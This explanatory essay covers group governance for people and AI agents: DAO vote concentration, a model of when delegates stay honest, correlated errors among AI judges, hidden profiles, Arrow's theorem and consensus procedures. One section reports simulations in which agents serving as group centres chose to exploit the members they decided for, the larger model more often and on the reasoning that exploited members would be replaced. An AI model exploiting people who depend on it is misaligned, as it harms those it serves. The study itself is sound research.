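Freeman wanted groups to write down their rules for making decisions. In a passage quoted in FLOSS Manuals' *Collaborative Futures*, she accepts that written rules usually leave the informal structure in place, but says they stop it from dominating and give members a way to challenge it. Critics such as Cathy Levine saw her proposal as a return to stifling bureaucracy, according to the introduction to a 1984 edition of *The tyranny of structurelessness*.

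Among agents too, influence doesn't always match formal position. Naming a chief executive made little difference in Anthropic's game-building trials. In Minegishi and colleagues' naming games, the agents usually adopted the strongest model's label, though nobody had put that model in charge.

### Organisations that vote by token

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, makes decisions by vote and carries them out with programs on a blockchain. Members hold tokens that they can buy and sell, and each token usually carries one vote. Many DAOs run financial services, and their members vote on matters such as how much people can borrow. Because anyone can read the blockchain, researchers can measure voting power far more precisely than Michels could.

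Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 large DAOs. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. Founders and investors often receive large shares at the start, and anyone rich enough can buy more, so that figure alone does not support Michels. Rules that DAOs introduced to protect voting or make it easier concentrated power further, which is better evidence for his view.

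One such rule makes voters lock up their tokens. Without it, an attacker can buy many tokens, vote to empty the treasury and then sell them. None of the DAOs in the study that require locking has suffered this kind of attack. But Curve, which runs a currency exchange, gives the most votes and the largest share of profits to people who lock their tokens for four years, and few want to give up being able to sell for that long. Many holders therefore hand their tokens to an intermediary called Convex, which locks them, takes a cut of the profits and gives the holders substitute tokens that they can sell at any time. Convex also gets the votes, and it now has 53 per cent of Curve's voting power. Similar intermediaries hold 57 per cent of the votes in a DAO called Angle and 65 per cent in one called Balancer.

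Registration has a similar effect. In the 36 DAOs that require it, holders have registered only 21 per cent of eligible tokens on average. Exchanges hold many of the rest for customers and generally don't vote. If ten holders own 15 per cent of the eligible tokens and register them all, and everyone else's registered tokens make up another 6 per cent of the eligible total, those ten have 71 per cent of the votes.

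Most DAOs also let members delegate their votes, much as Michels's party members did. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, conclude that this amplifies inequality. One way to check is to count the fewest parties that together hold more than half of the votes, which *SoK* (2025), a survey of such methods, calls the Nakamoto coefficient. In Compound, a lending service, 19 addresses held half of the tokens, but only 13 delegates held half of the delegated votes. In Uniswap, an exchange, at most 8 addresses held half of the tokens, while 16 delegates held half of the delegated votes. Messias and Ide's conclusion therefore fits Compound better than Uniswap.

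Pahari and colleagues suspect that delegates who are already powerful attract more votes because Tally, a website where members choose delegates, lists the most powerful first. That is plausible, but they did not test whether a different order would change members' choices. They also found that the effect of delegation varied. In about 40 per cent of the DAOs that allow it, the ten largest delegates had about the same share of the votes as the ten largest direct voters.

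DAOs have the written rules that Freeman wanted, but members may still not know who governs them. In the European Central Bank working paper *Who to regulate?*, Born, Gati and colleagues could not identify about a third of the top voters in four DAOs. Anyone can see how an unidentified delegate voted, but not whether the delegate works for a competitor. The data come from 2022 and 2023, and the concentration of power changed little between the paper's two sets of figures.

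### How large can an honest group be?

Members of most DAOs can take their votes back from a delegate at any time. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models when the threat of losing those votes is enough to keep delegates honest.

In one model, the members of each group split a fixed cost equally every round. One member, the centre, makes the decisions. The centre can exploit another member, for example by moving that member's jobs to the back of a queue and taking the time for itself. Members can leave only at the end of a lock-in period.

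| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of members, including the centre | |
| κ | Fixed cost that the group pays each round | 12 |
| d | What the centre gains each round by exploiting one member | 1 |
| α | Chance that exploitation makes the member leave when the lock-in ends | 0.8 |
| δ | Chance that play continues after each round | 0.9 |
| L | Rounds in a lock-in period | 1 or 3 |

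If the centre starts exploiting a member at the beginning of a lock-in period, it gains d in the first round, d again in the second if play continues, and so on for L rounds. On average, it gains

d + δd + … + δ^(L−1)d = d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ).

If the member then leaves, the centre's share of the fixed cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1). The difference is κ/[m(m − 1)] per round, which the centre has to pay for as long as play continues. Since the member leaves with probability α, the centre's average loss is

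α × κ/[m(m − 1)] × δ^L/(1 − δ).

The centre has no reason to exploit the member if this loss is at least as large as the gain. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / [d(1 − δ^L)].

With the example values and a lock-in of one round, the right-hand side is 86.4. A group of nine meets the condition, because 9 × 8 = 72, but a group of ten does not, because 10 × 9 = 90. With a lock-in of three rounds, the right-hand side falls to 25.8 and the largest accountable group has five members. The longer lock-in gives the centre more rounds to exploit the member and delays the centre's loss when the member leaves.

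The condition puts a limit on size because each member matters less to the centre as the group grows.

| Members | Each member's share of the cost | Rise in the centre's share if one member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The threat of leaving protects members less as a group grows. A centre pays twice as much if its only other member leaves, but only slightly more if one of 29 others does. Yet the group of 30 is the cheapest to belong to, so members have a reason to join groups too large for that threat to protect them.

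Groups can also be too small to be worth joining, because members lose something by letting the centre decide for them. Suppose this loss is 8 per round. Someone alone pays 12, while an ordinary member of a group of three pays 4 and loses 8, so three is the smallest size worth joining. With a three-round lock-in, 30 people who all want to share costs and have an honest centre must therefore form between six and ten groups, which makes the arrangement polycentric.

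The formula does not predict that people will form groups of the right size, or that larger groups will break up. It also leaves out courts, audits and the centre's reputation, and it assumes that members leave one at a time and that nobody replaces them.

### Thirty agents choose their leaders

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then tested groups of 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models. They ran five matched pairs of simulations, in which all 30 agents began under a single centre in one simulation and on their own in the other. Each simulation had 20 lock-in periods of five rounds. Exploited members always noticed and had to leave when the period ended. With the values used, groups of three to seven were large enough to be worth joining and small enough to meet the condition for an honest centre.

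Several centres emerged in every simulation. In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups had between three and seven members, but the arrangement never settled. Agents moved to larger groups to save on costs, and one group reached 14 members. Centres exploited their members, who left to join other groups or start their own, and the new groups then grew.

The centres kept most of what the groups saved by sharing costs. They took 92 per cent of the savings when the agents had started on their own. When the agents had started under one centre, the centres took 104 per cent, so the other members did worse than they would have done alone.

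The researchers also gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same decisions that Luna's agents had faced. Both models almost always volunteered to be a centre when they could. Sol chose to start exploiting at least one more member in 42 per cent of 1,988 decisions, compared with 32 per cent for Luna. Even in groups of three to seven, Sol did so in 31 per cent of decisions and Luna in 21 per cent.

Sol's written explanations suggest why. When Sol exploited someone and Luna did not, Luna mostly wrote about the higher costs of losing members, while Sol mostly wrote that other agents would replace them. A model's explanation may not be its real reason, but Sol's was reasonable, because agents who had left a centre could often return later and others could take their places. If a replacement arrives after one lock-in period, the centre bears the extra cost for only L rounds, and the condition becomes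 m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L/d. With the values in the simulations, the largest accountable group then shrinks from seven members to two, which is too small to be worth joining.

The larger model may therefore have exploited more because it understood the game better. But Sol only answered single questions from Luna's simulations, so nobody knows what a whole group running on Sol would do. The instructions also told agents to maximise their own payoff and described exploitation in neutral terms, as an "alternative treatment". Agents might act differently if they worked for real people and could recognise the harm.

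### What keeps a centre honest?

Making it easier to leave helps, as the example with the shorter lock-in shows, but it does little if newcomers quickly replace the members who leave. In the simulations, agents could not see how a centre had treated others, so they could not avoid a bad one until it had exploited them. A shared record of why members left would make it harder for a bad centre to replace them.

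A threat to leave together is stronger than a threat to leave alone. In the example with a three-round lock-in, a centre with 29 other members gains 2.71 on average by exploiting one of them. If only that member might leave, the centre's expected loss is 0.08. If 17 members would leave together, the expected loss rises to 3.05, which is enough to deter the centre. However, the 17 need to know about the exploitation, agree to act and have somewhere else to go. The threat also works better when the centre exploits a few members than when it exploits many. A centre that exploits all 29 gains about 79 and expects to lose only about 68, even if they would all leave together.

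Short terms of office can give less protection than they seem to. Two of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, elect seven-member councils for six months. Voters cannot withdraw their support during that time, so it counts as a lock-in period in the model. The old council also has to hand over control of the shared funds itself, because the program does not transfer it automatically. Shorter terms would let voters act sooner, but a leader who cannot serve again has less reason to care whether members leave afterwards.

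Rotation limits how much power any one leader can take, and it spreads the skills that Michels thought made officials hard to replace. Freeman recommended it, but warned that if people change jobs too often, nobody learns to do any job well.

Caps on votes reduce the power of the largest holders directly. Under quadratic voting, a holder's votes equal the square root of their tokens. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) proves that this reduces the largest holders' share of the votes and increases the smallest holders' share. Suppose one person has 900 tokens and 100 others have one each. The large holder has 90 per cent of the votes with one vote per token, but only 30 votes out of 130, or 23 per cent, with quadratic voting. They can get back to 90 per cent by spreading their tokens over 900 accounts, which is the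 Sybil attack again. Only two of the 48 DAOs check voters' identities, and in one of them, Goldfinch, holders have registered less than 1 per cent of the tokens.

Letting members divide their votes among several delegates may be more practical. Pahari and colleagues found only one DAO that allowed this, 0x Protocol, and it was also the only one where delegated votes were less concentrated than direct votes. They propose that exchanges use the same method to pass votes on to the customers who own the tokens.

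Audits look like the most promising remedy for large groups, because a penalty can work at any group size and whether or not anyone leaves. If an auditor catches one case in four, a penalty of 11 for each exploited member averages 2.75, which is more than the average gain of 2.71. The auditor also has power, so members need a way to replace the auditor, as Valencia's farmers can replace a syndic.

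## How can a group protect the member who disagrees?

An auditor who finds that money is missing may be the only one in the group who knows it. Unlike the choice of a file format, whether the money is missing is a question of fact, so the others can't settle it by outvoting the auditor. Following the majority on such questions is safe only if the majority tends to be right.

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave a reason to expect this, now known as his jury theorem. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right whatever the others say. All three are right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. The table compares independent judges with judges who always make the same mistakes.

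| Judges | Majority right, independent judges | Majority right, identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 70% |
| 21 | 97% | 70% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority is almost certain to be right if there are enough independent judges. The theorem also assumes that there are only two options and that the judges are equally good and better than chance (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026). If each of eleven judges were right only 30 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 8 per cent of the time.

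### Eleven judges, or one judge eleven times?

Agents built on the same model come close to the last column. Eighteen game-building agents gave their work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic told each member of another group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic pictures by following rays of light, or a compiler, which translates programs into a form that computers can run. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

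Such choices have no right answer, so they are only indirect evidence about mistakes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured mistakes directly. They asked 28 models to judge about 1,550 items, such as whether a program was correct or whether evidence supported a claim. They estimated how strongly the errors of each pair of judges were correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For repeated answers from one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. Taking the majority of three such answers gained almost nothing.

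Using different models helps only partly. Li and Hai still found an average correlation of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. If each judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time, then for most of the correlations they measured between families, the majority would be wrong between 4 and 18 per cent of the time, even with an unlimited number of judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent judges a panel is worth. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, then

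effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent above about 2.6 votes. If each of the nine judges were right 70 per cent of the time, their majority would be right about 74 per cent of the time, according to an approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). The majority would be right 90 per cent of the time if the judges were independent.

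Kohli's main test asked whether one sentence followed from another. The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 per cent of the questions, and its best member on 71.8 per cent. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 per cent.

Some of these errors may be different readings of an ambiguous sentence, since Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Panels of people were worth about four to six votes, but that comparison favours people because the right answers came from a human majority.

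Disagreement is normal even in a good panel. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, at least two will dissent 61 per cent of the time, although the majority is almost never wrong. Eleven independent judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time should all agree on only 2 per cent of questions. If they agree much more often, either the questions are easy or the judges are not independent.

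### A fact that only one member has

Sometimes the majority is wrong because nobody has all the facts. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give the example of four agents choosing where to send people during a flood. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels and supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has a school with little privacy and that a mudslide has blocked its footpaths.

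Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave the road to North Hill, but no agent can work that out alone. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

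Anthropic tested groups of four agents on hidden profiles with two options, such as two people to hire or two properties to buy. The shared facts favoured the worse option, while the private facts favoured the better one. In each of 400 episodes per model, the agents discussed the choice and then voted. The better option won a majority about 85 per cent of the time with Claude Mythos 5, but only 17 to 36 per cent of the time with the other models, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

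Part of the difficulty is that any member can mention a shared fact, but only one can mention a private fact. Suppose each of the four agents mentions a random half of what it knows. The group will hear a given shared fact 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴) but a given private fact only 50 per cent. It will hear both of the facts that rule out the bridge only 25 per cent of the time.

To test whether agents also struggled to use the facts they heard, Li and colleagues made each agent state everything it knew in the first round. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4 to 93 per cent with GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 98 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could combine the facts well but had not brought them up. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, though the tasks also differed.

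People have the same trouble. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites an analysis of 65 studies that found groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when they faced a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts. The table gives some results for people and agents.

| | Right with a hidden profile | Right with all the facts |
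|---|---|---|
| People, Stasser and Titus (1985) | 18% | 83% |
| People, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* | 35% | 100% |
| People, Li and colleagues | 39% | 60% |
| Agents, Li and colleagues, average of 15 models | 30% | 81% |
| Agents, Anthropic, Mythos 5 | about 85% | nearly 100% |
| Agents, Anthropic, other models | 17–36% | nearly 100% |

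The tasks differed, so we can't use the table to rank people against agents. But it does suggest that most models share a human weakness and that a strong enough model can largely overcome it.

Disagreement helped the human groups. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, after each student had privately picked a favourite. When all three students began with the same wrong favourite, 7 per cent of groups chose the right candidate, compared with 26 per cent when they disagreed but were all wrong, and 62 per cent when one of them already favoured the right candidate.

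Even a dissenter who is wrong can help a group. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed from the start, members compared favourites and made their choice without mentioning any facts.

### When results spread too quickly

A hidden profile is easier to solve if everyone shares everything, because the group already has the facts it needs. If the group still has to gather those facts, sharing can do harm. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who learn about a new option only by trying it.

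Suppose ten doctors know that an old treatment cures half of their patients. A new one cures slightly more, but they don't know that. Each doctor uses whichever treatment looks better so far. If the new treatment does badly by chance in its first trials and all ten doctors see the results, they may all go back to the old one. Nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, fewer of them see the bad results, and someone is more likely to keep trying the new treatment.

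In simulations where the new treatment cured 50.1 per cent of patients, ten researchers settled on it 89 per cent of the time when they all shared results, and 97 per cent of the time when each shared with two neighbours. The researchers who shared only with neighbours took longer to settle.

The benefit of cutting communication depends on the problem being hard. It shrinks or disappears when the new treatment is clearly better, trials are large, or there are many researchers. Critics have concluded that cutting communication is poor general advice. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* changed several of the model's assumptions and got very different results under different conditions.

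Limited sharing also works by preserving existing differences, so it may do little for copies of one model that start with the same opinion. It seems more useful when groups begin with different approaches, as when OpenAI kept its groups of agents working on mathematics apart. Asaria and colleagues have their research agents present results at occasional conferences, which gives different approaches time to develop before everyone sees which one is ahead. The researchers don't yet know how often the agents should meet.

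### What protection costs

Törnberg recommends that reviewers record their assessments before seeing one another's. This stops them from copying whoever speaks first. But each reviewer has to do the whole job, and copies of one model may still make the same mistake independently. In a hidden profile, the first judgments are also nearly all wrong. In Li and colleagues' initial tests, agents running on GPT-4.1 were right less than 1 per cent of the time before they talked.

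Reviewers should record facts as well as verdicts. Li and colleagues tried a procedure in which each agent spends two rounds giving one or two facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong, then summarises the strongest evidence and any remaining doubt before voting. Accuracy rose from 4 to 80 per cent with GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 73 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The procedure takes few extra messages, but an agent with a long list of facts could still leave out the one that matters.

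Törnberg also recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Different operators make favouritism less likely, but they may all use the same model. Reviewers from different families can also make the same mistakes. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's worth fell from 2.18 votes to 1.93 because the best judges tended to fail on the same questions. Giving reviewers different evidence may help more. One could read a program's code, another could run it, and a person could try to use it.

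A group can also appoint someone to disagree. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that human teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict, which could make the decisions harder to carry out. In Li and colleagues' tests of AI agents, appointing one dissenter in a group of four raised accuracy from 23 to 49 per cent with GPT-4.1 but cut it from 89 to 31 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

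Appointed dissenters may not keep dissenting. Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026), in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, told pairs of agents to hold the same strong political opinion and had them talk to each other. The agents often drifted away from that opinion, especially if it was conservative, even though nobody argued against it. The nine models tested were older, but the result is a reason to prefer dissenters who have found a real problem over appointed ones.

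Rewards give members a reason to look for problems. In Asaria and colleagues' system, sceptics compete for computing time to repeat or refute other agents' work. They never exchange messages with the agents they check, and the system records negative results as contributions. This checking takes computing time away from new research, and rewards can attract worthless challenges. If a successful challenge pays £10 and a failed one costs nothing, an agent would gain by challenging everything. If the agent must put down a £1 deposit, which it loses when the challenge fails, challenging pays only when the chance of success is above one in eleven. But the deposit also discourages a member who is right and expects the judges to get it wrong.

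Appeals give the member who disagrees a second chance. Törnberg would have decision-makers record their reasons and let an independent body overturn their decisions, but warns that appeals can repeat the original bias. If the appeal judges run on the same model as the first panel and see the same evidence, they will probably reach the same answer. Appeals also take time, so they work better for decisions the group can reverse, such as rejecting a paper, than for those people act on immediately, such as crossing a bridge.

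A group can also let a few objections outweigh a majority. Suppose five independent reviewers each approve 80 per cent of good proposals and 25 per cent of bad ones.

| Approvals needed | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 10% | 6% |
| Four of five | 2% | 26% |
| All five | 0.1% | 67% |

Letting any one reviewer veto a proposal blocks nearly every bad one but also two thirds of the good ones. The best rule depends on whether approving a bad proposal or rejecting a good one does more harm. In Li and Hai's tests, setting the number of required approvals according to these harms reduced the average loss by about 13 per cent compared with majority voting. Also allowing for errors that reviewers share raised the reduction to about 16 per cent. A veto gives little protection if the reviewers all think alike, since five identical reviewers would still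 approve 25 per cent of the bad proposals. Under a milder rule, one objection triggers a closer look without blocking the proposal.

### A liar or a witness?

Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical in general would help them deal with a lying source but make them worse at hidden profiles. In its test with a lying source, agents did better if they distrusted the one report that contradicted the others. A hidden profile requires the opposite, because agents do better there if they take the one member who disagrees seriously.

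Suppose that in 100 cases one member contradicts everyone else, and that this member is lying in 50 of them and telling the truth in the other 50. The group makes 50 mistakes if it always ignores the lone member or always believes them, and about 50 if it decides by coin flip. If the lone member were lying in 80 of the cases, always ignoring them would be the best of these three policies, but the group would reject all 20 truthful witnesses. A check that is right nine times in ten would leave about 10 mistakes in both situations.

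Distrust also slows learning when nobody is lying. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) used simulations like Zollman's and found that communities took longer to reach the truth when members gave less weight to their neighbours' evidence.

Human institutions vary how much they trust different sources. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Agents could likewise ask whether a source benefits from being believed, whether it has been right before and whether anyone can check what it says. But checking takes time, which a liar can waste with false alarms. The group should therefore start where a mistake would be worst and a quick check is enough, such as a phone call to the dam in the flood example.

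## How can people with different values share one system of agents?

People can call a dam to find out whether it is about to release water. But even if they agree on exactly where the water will go, they may disagree about whether a valley should flood its farms to save its church, because they care about different things. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that some values have no common measure, so nobody can work out how much liberty is worth a given amount of equality. *The Specification Trap* (2025) explains that if he was right, some conflicts have no solution that preserves everything important.

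Suppose agents run the valley's floodgates and can keep only one of three places dry: the farms, the church or a nature reserve. The valley council's three members rank them as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Farms | Church | Reserve |
| Omar | Church | Reserve | Farms |
| Lena | Reserve | Farms | Church |

Ruth and Lena prefer the farms to the church, Ruth and Omar prefer the church to the reserve, and Omar and Lena prefer the reserve to the farms. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever place the agents protect, two of the three members would prefer the same alternative. Condorcet, who gave us the jury theorem, also described this kind of cycle.

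The council could vote on two places and then put the winner against the third. If it starts with the farms and the church, the reserve wins in the end. If it starts with the church and the reserve, the farms win, and if it starts with the reserve and the farms, the church wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result.

### What Arrow proved

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better voting method could avoid this trouble. In 1951 he proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out:

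- The method works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking, which may contain ties but never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts that option higher.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority votes on pairs of options can produce a cycle, which breaks the second condition. A points system avoids cycles but breaks the last one. Suppose each council member gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third, and the three places get three points each. Then Omar moves the reserve below the farms, which gives the farms four points and leaves the church with three. The group now prefers the farms to the church, although nobody has changed their mind about those two. If Omar's new ranking is honest, he can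 restore the tie by pretending that he still prefers the reserve to the farms.

Arrow's theorem rules out a method that meets all five conditions, but a group can still make decisions by giving one of them up. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, and it causes no trouble when people's preferences fit along a single scale. If the council is choosing a low, medium or high river level, and each member likes a level less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces no cycle. The winner is the favourite of the member in the middle.

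Groups can also use information beyond rankings, such as how strongly each person feels. Arrow doubted this would help, because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's strength of feeling to another's.

People who share agents face this problem even if they never vote, because someone has to decide how the agents will treat all of them. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out that this training largely sidesteps the question of how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

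### Do people need to agree on values?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, argue that people can live together without settling their disagreements about values. They reject the assumption, which they consider widespread in AI safety research, that rational people with enough time and information would all arrive at one ethics. In their view, societies hold together through conventions, courts, negotiation and habits of compromise. Legislators who disagree about almost everything can still pass laws because they follow the same procedures. Someone who loses a court case may accept the ruling because the process seemed fair, because the police would enforce it, or because they benefit from having courts.

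Much of everyday life supports this argument, but some conventions are easier to accept than others. Drivers hardly mind which side of the road they use, while losing crops matters a great deal to the farmers in the valley. The farmers may accept one flood under a fair procedure and still refuse to be the ones who lose every year.

Leibo and colleagues also hold that standards of evidence vary between cultures as other norms do, so they mostly reject the distinction between fact and opinion. Their case for living with disagreement doesn't depend on this claim. Ruth and Omar can disagree about the church permanently, but they both need a correct reading of the river's height.

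### Local rules and a common floor

One way to live with disagreement is to let each community make its own rules and have only a few rules that apply to everyone. On Reddit, a discussion site, volunteers run the communities, so one can ban jokes while another allows only jokes, but the company's rules against threats apply to all. Leibo and colleagues propose something similar for AI, in which the company that supplies a model would keep basic safety limits and others would adapt the model to their own setting. An assistant for comedy writers could then offer a rude joke that would be out of place in technical support.

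Local rules work best when their effects stay local. If the highest village in the valley tells its agents to keep its fields dry, the water flows to the villages below, which had no vote on the rule. Leibo and colleagues accept that a group's norms often reach outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They think a society must often find ways to manage such claims instead of rejecting them.

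Local rules can also trap a minority inside a community. Southern states in the US once required Black and white children to attend separate schools. The Supreme Court ruled against this in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, and three years later President Eisenhower sent soldiers to escort nine Black students into a school in Little Rock, Arkansas. Leibo and colleagues cite the enforcement of this ruling as an example of how coercion can help people live together. But segregation had also been a settled arrangement, and ending it caused years of conflict. To explain why the government was right to step in, we need a standard other than keeping the peace.

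That is a strong reason to want a common moral floor, a few protections that no local rule can remove. H. L. A. Hart gave a practical argument for one in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Anyone can be hurt, and nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else alone, so a society needs rules against violence and theft if it is to last. But Hart recognised that a society can survive while denying this protection to some of its members, as slave-owning societies did. Protecting the weak therefore has to rest on the moral claim that they count too.

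Leibo and colleagues doubt that anyone can write neutral principles of this kind, because the writers' own culture will shape them. People who agree that agents must not harm anyone may still disagree about whether refusing to make a cake is a harm. This is a good reason to keep the minimum rules few and let people challenge how others apply them, but a weaker reason to have none, because the local majority's culture would then decide everything.

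### Leaving with a copy

A minority that can't change the rules may be able to leave, and people who share software can sometimes take a copy of it with them. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in an investment fund on Ethereum and took about $50 million worth of Ethereum's currency. Most users switched to a version of the transaction record that returned the money. Others believed nobody should ever rewrite the record and kept the original going as Ethereum Classic. Neither side had to convince the other, and anyone who had held the currency before the split now held it on both versions.

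Agents should make this easier, because an operator can copy a group of them and change their instructions within minutes. But the valley has only one river, so a second group with different instructions would compete with the first for control of the gates.

Even where people can copy a system, they may lose too much by leaving it. Suppose an online market has 1,000 members, and each gains 1p a day from every other member they can trade with. A hundred of them dislike the rules so much that each would pay £5 a day to avoid them. If all 100 leave together with a perfect copy of the market, each loses 900 trading partners, worth £9 a day, so they are better off staying, and the majority can ignore them. Shared standards that let agents trade across both markets would reduce that loss and make leaving a more useful option for people with unusual values and for people with a bad leader.

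### Answering objections instead of counting votes

When people have to stay together, the minority can at least insist that the majority give reasons. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that computers use to communicate, tries to work this way. It has no formal members, so deciding who could vote would be hard. Its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead.

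*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes a chair who asks whether everyone is happy with format A, hears complaints, then asks about format B and hears even more. A better question is whether anyone can't live with format A, and why. The group then has to address each objection by changing the plan or explaining why the problem isn't worth fixing, though the objector may stay unhappy. To gauge opinion, chairs sometimes ask people to hum, so that nobody mistakes the result for a vote.

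The number of supporters matters little under this procedure. If 100 people support a standard, five warn that it will clog the network, and nobody answers the warning, there is no rough consensus. Resnick also imagines someone who loses an argument and gets 100 colleagues, some from the sales department, to write in support. If the chair asks each of them for new information and none has any, the group can go ahead with only five people in favour.

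This is a good defence against someone who invents extra supporters, but agents could weaken it. Salespeople fall silent when a chair asks them a technical question, whereas 100 agents could each reply with a plausible page of argument that the chair would have to read.

The procedure depends heavily on the chair, who decides when the group has answered an objection, though participants can appeal. It also suits engineers better than the valley, because people who write network standards mostly want the network to work and can test whether it does. If Omar objects that the church is sacred, Ruth can't answer him by showing that the farms feed more people. But part of his objection may be practical. If he mainly fears for the paintings, the agents could give enough warning to move them.

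Resnick rejects deals in which each side drops its objection to the other's proposal, because the resulting standard has two flaws. That makes sense for a standard, but when people simply want different things, such a deal may be the best result available, as it often is when people bargain with money.

### Support from opposite sides

Another approach is to look for proposals that people on opposite sides already support. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users write notes that correct or explain misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which ones everyone sees. At first it published notes with a high enough share of positive ratings, so a large group with one political view could get its notes published. In February 2022 X switched to a method called bridging, which favours notes that get good ratings from people who usually disagree.

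The algorithm tries to predict every rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, with the formula

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position).

The algorithm estimates raters' positions from their past ratings, without being given labels for who is on the left or right. *Request a Note* (2025) describes how it then gives each note two numbers, one for how helpful people find the note in general and one for how much it divides them. Only the first number determines whether the note appears.

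Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Ninety have position +1 and ten have position −1. The average is 0.3, and nobody is unusually generous.

| | Ratings from the 90 | Ratings from the 10 | Helpful overall | Note's helpfulness | Note's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note X | All helpful | All unhelpful | 90% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Note Y | 80% helpful | 80% helpful | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |

For note X, the formula has to give 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the large group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the small one. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) gives the old threshold as 84 per cent positive ratings and the new one as a helpfulness of 0.4. The old rule would therefore publish only X, and the new one only Y. The real algorithm also pulls its estimates towards zero, so notes with few ratings are less likely to be published.

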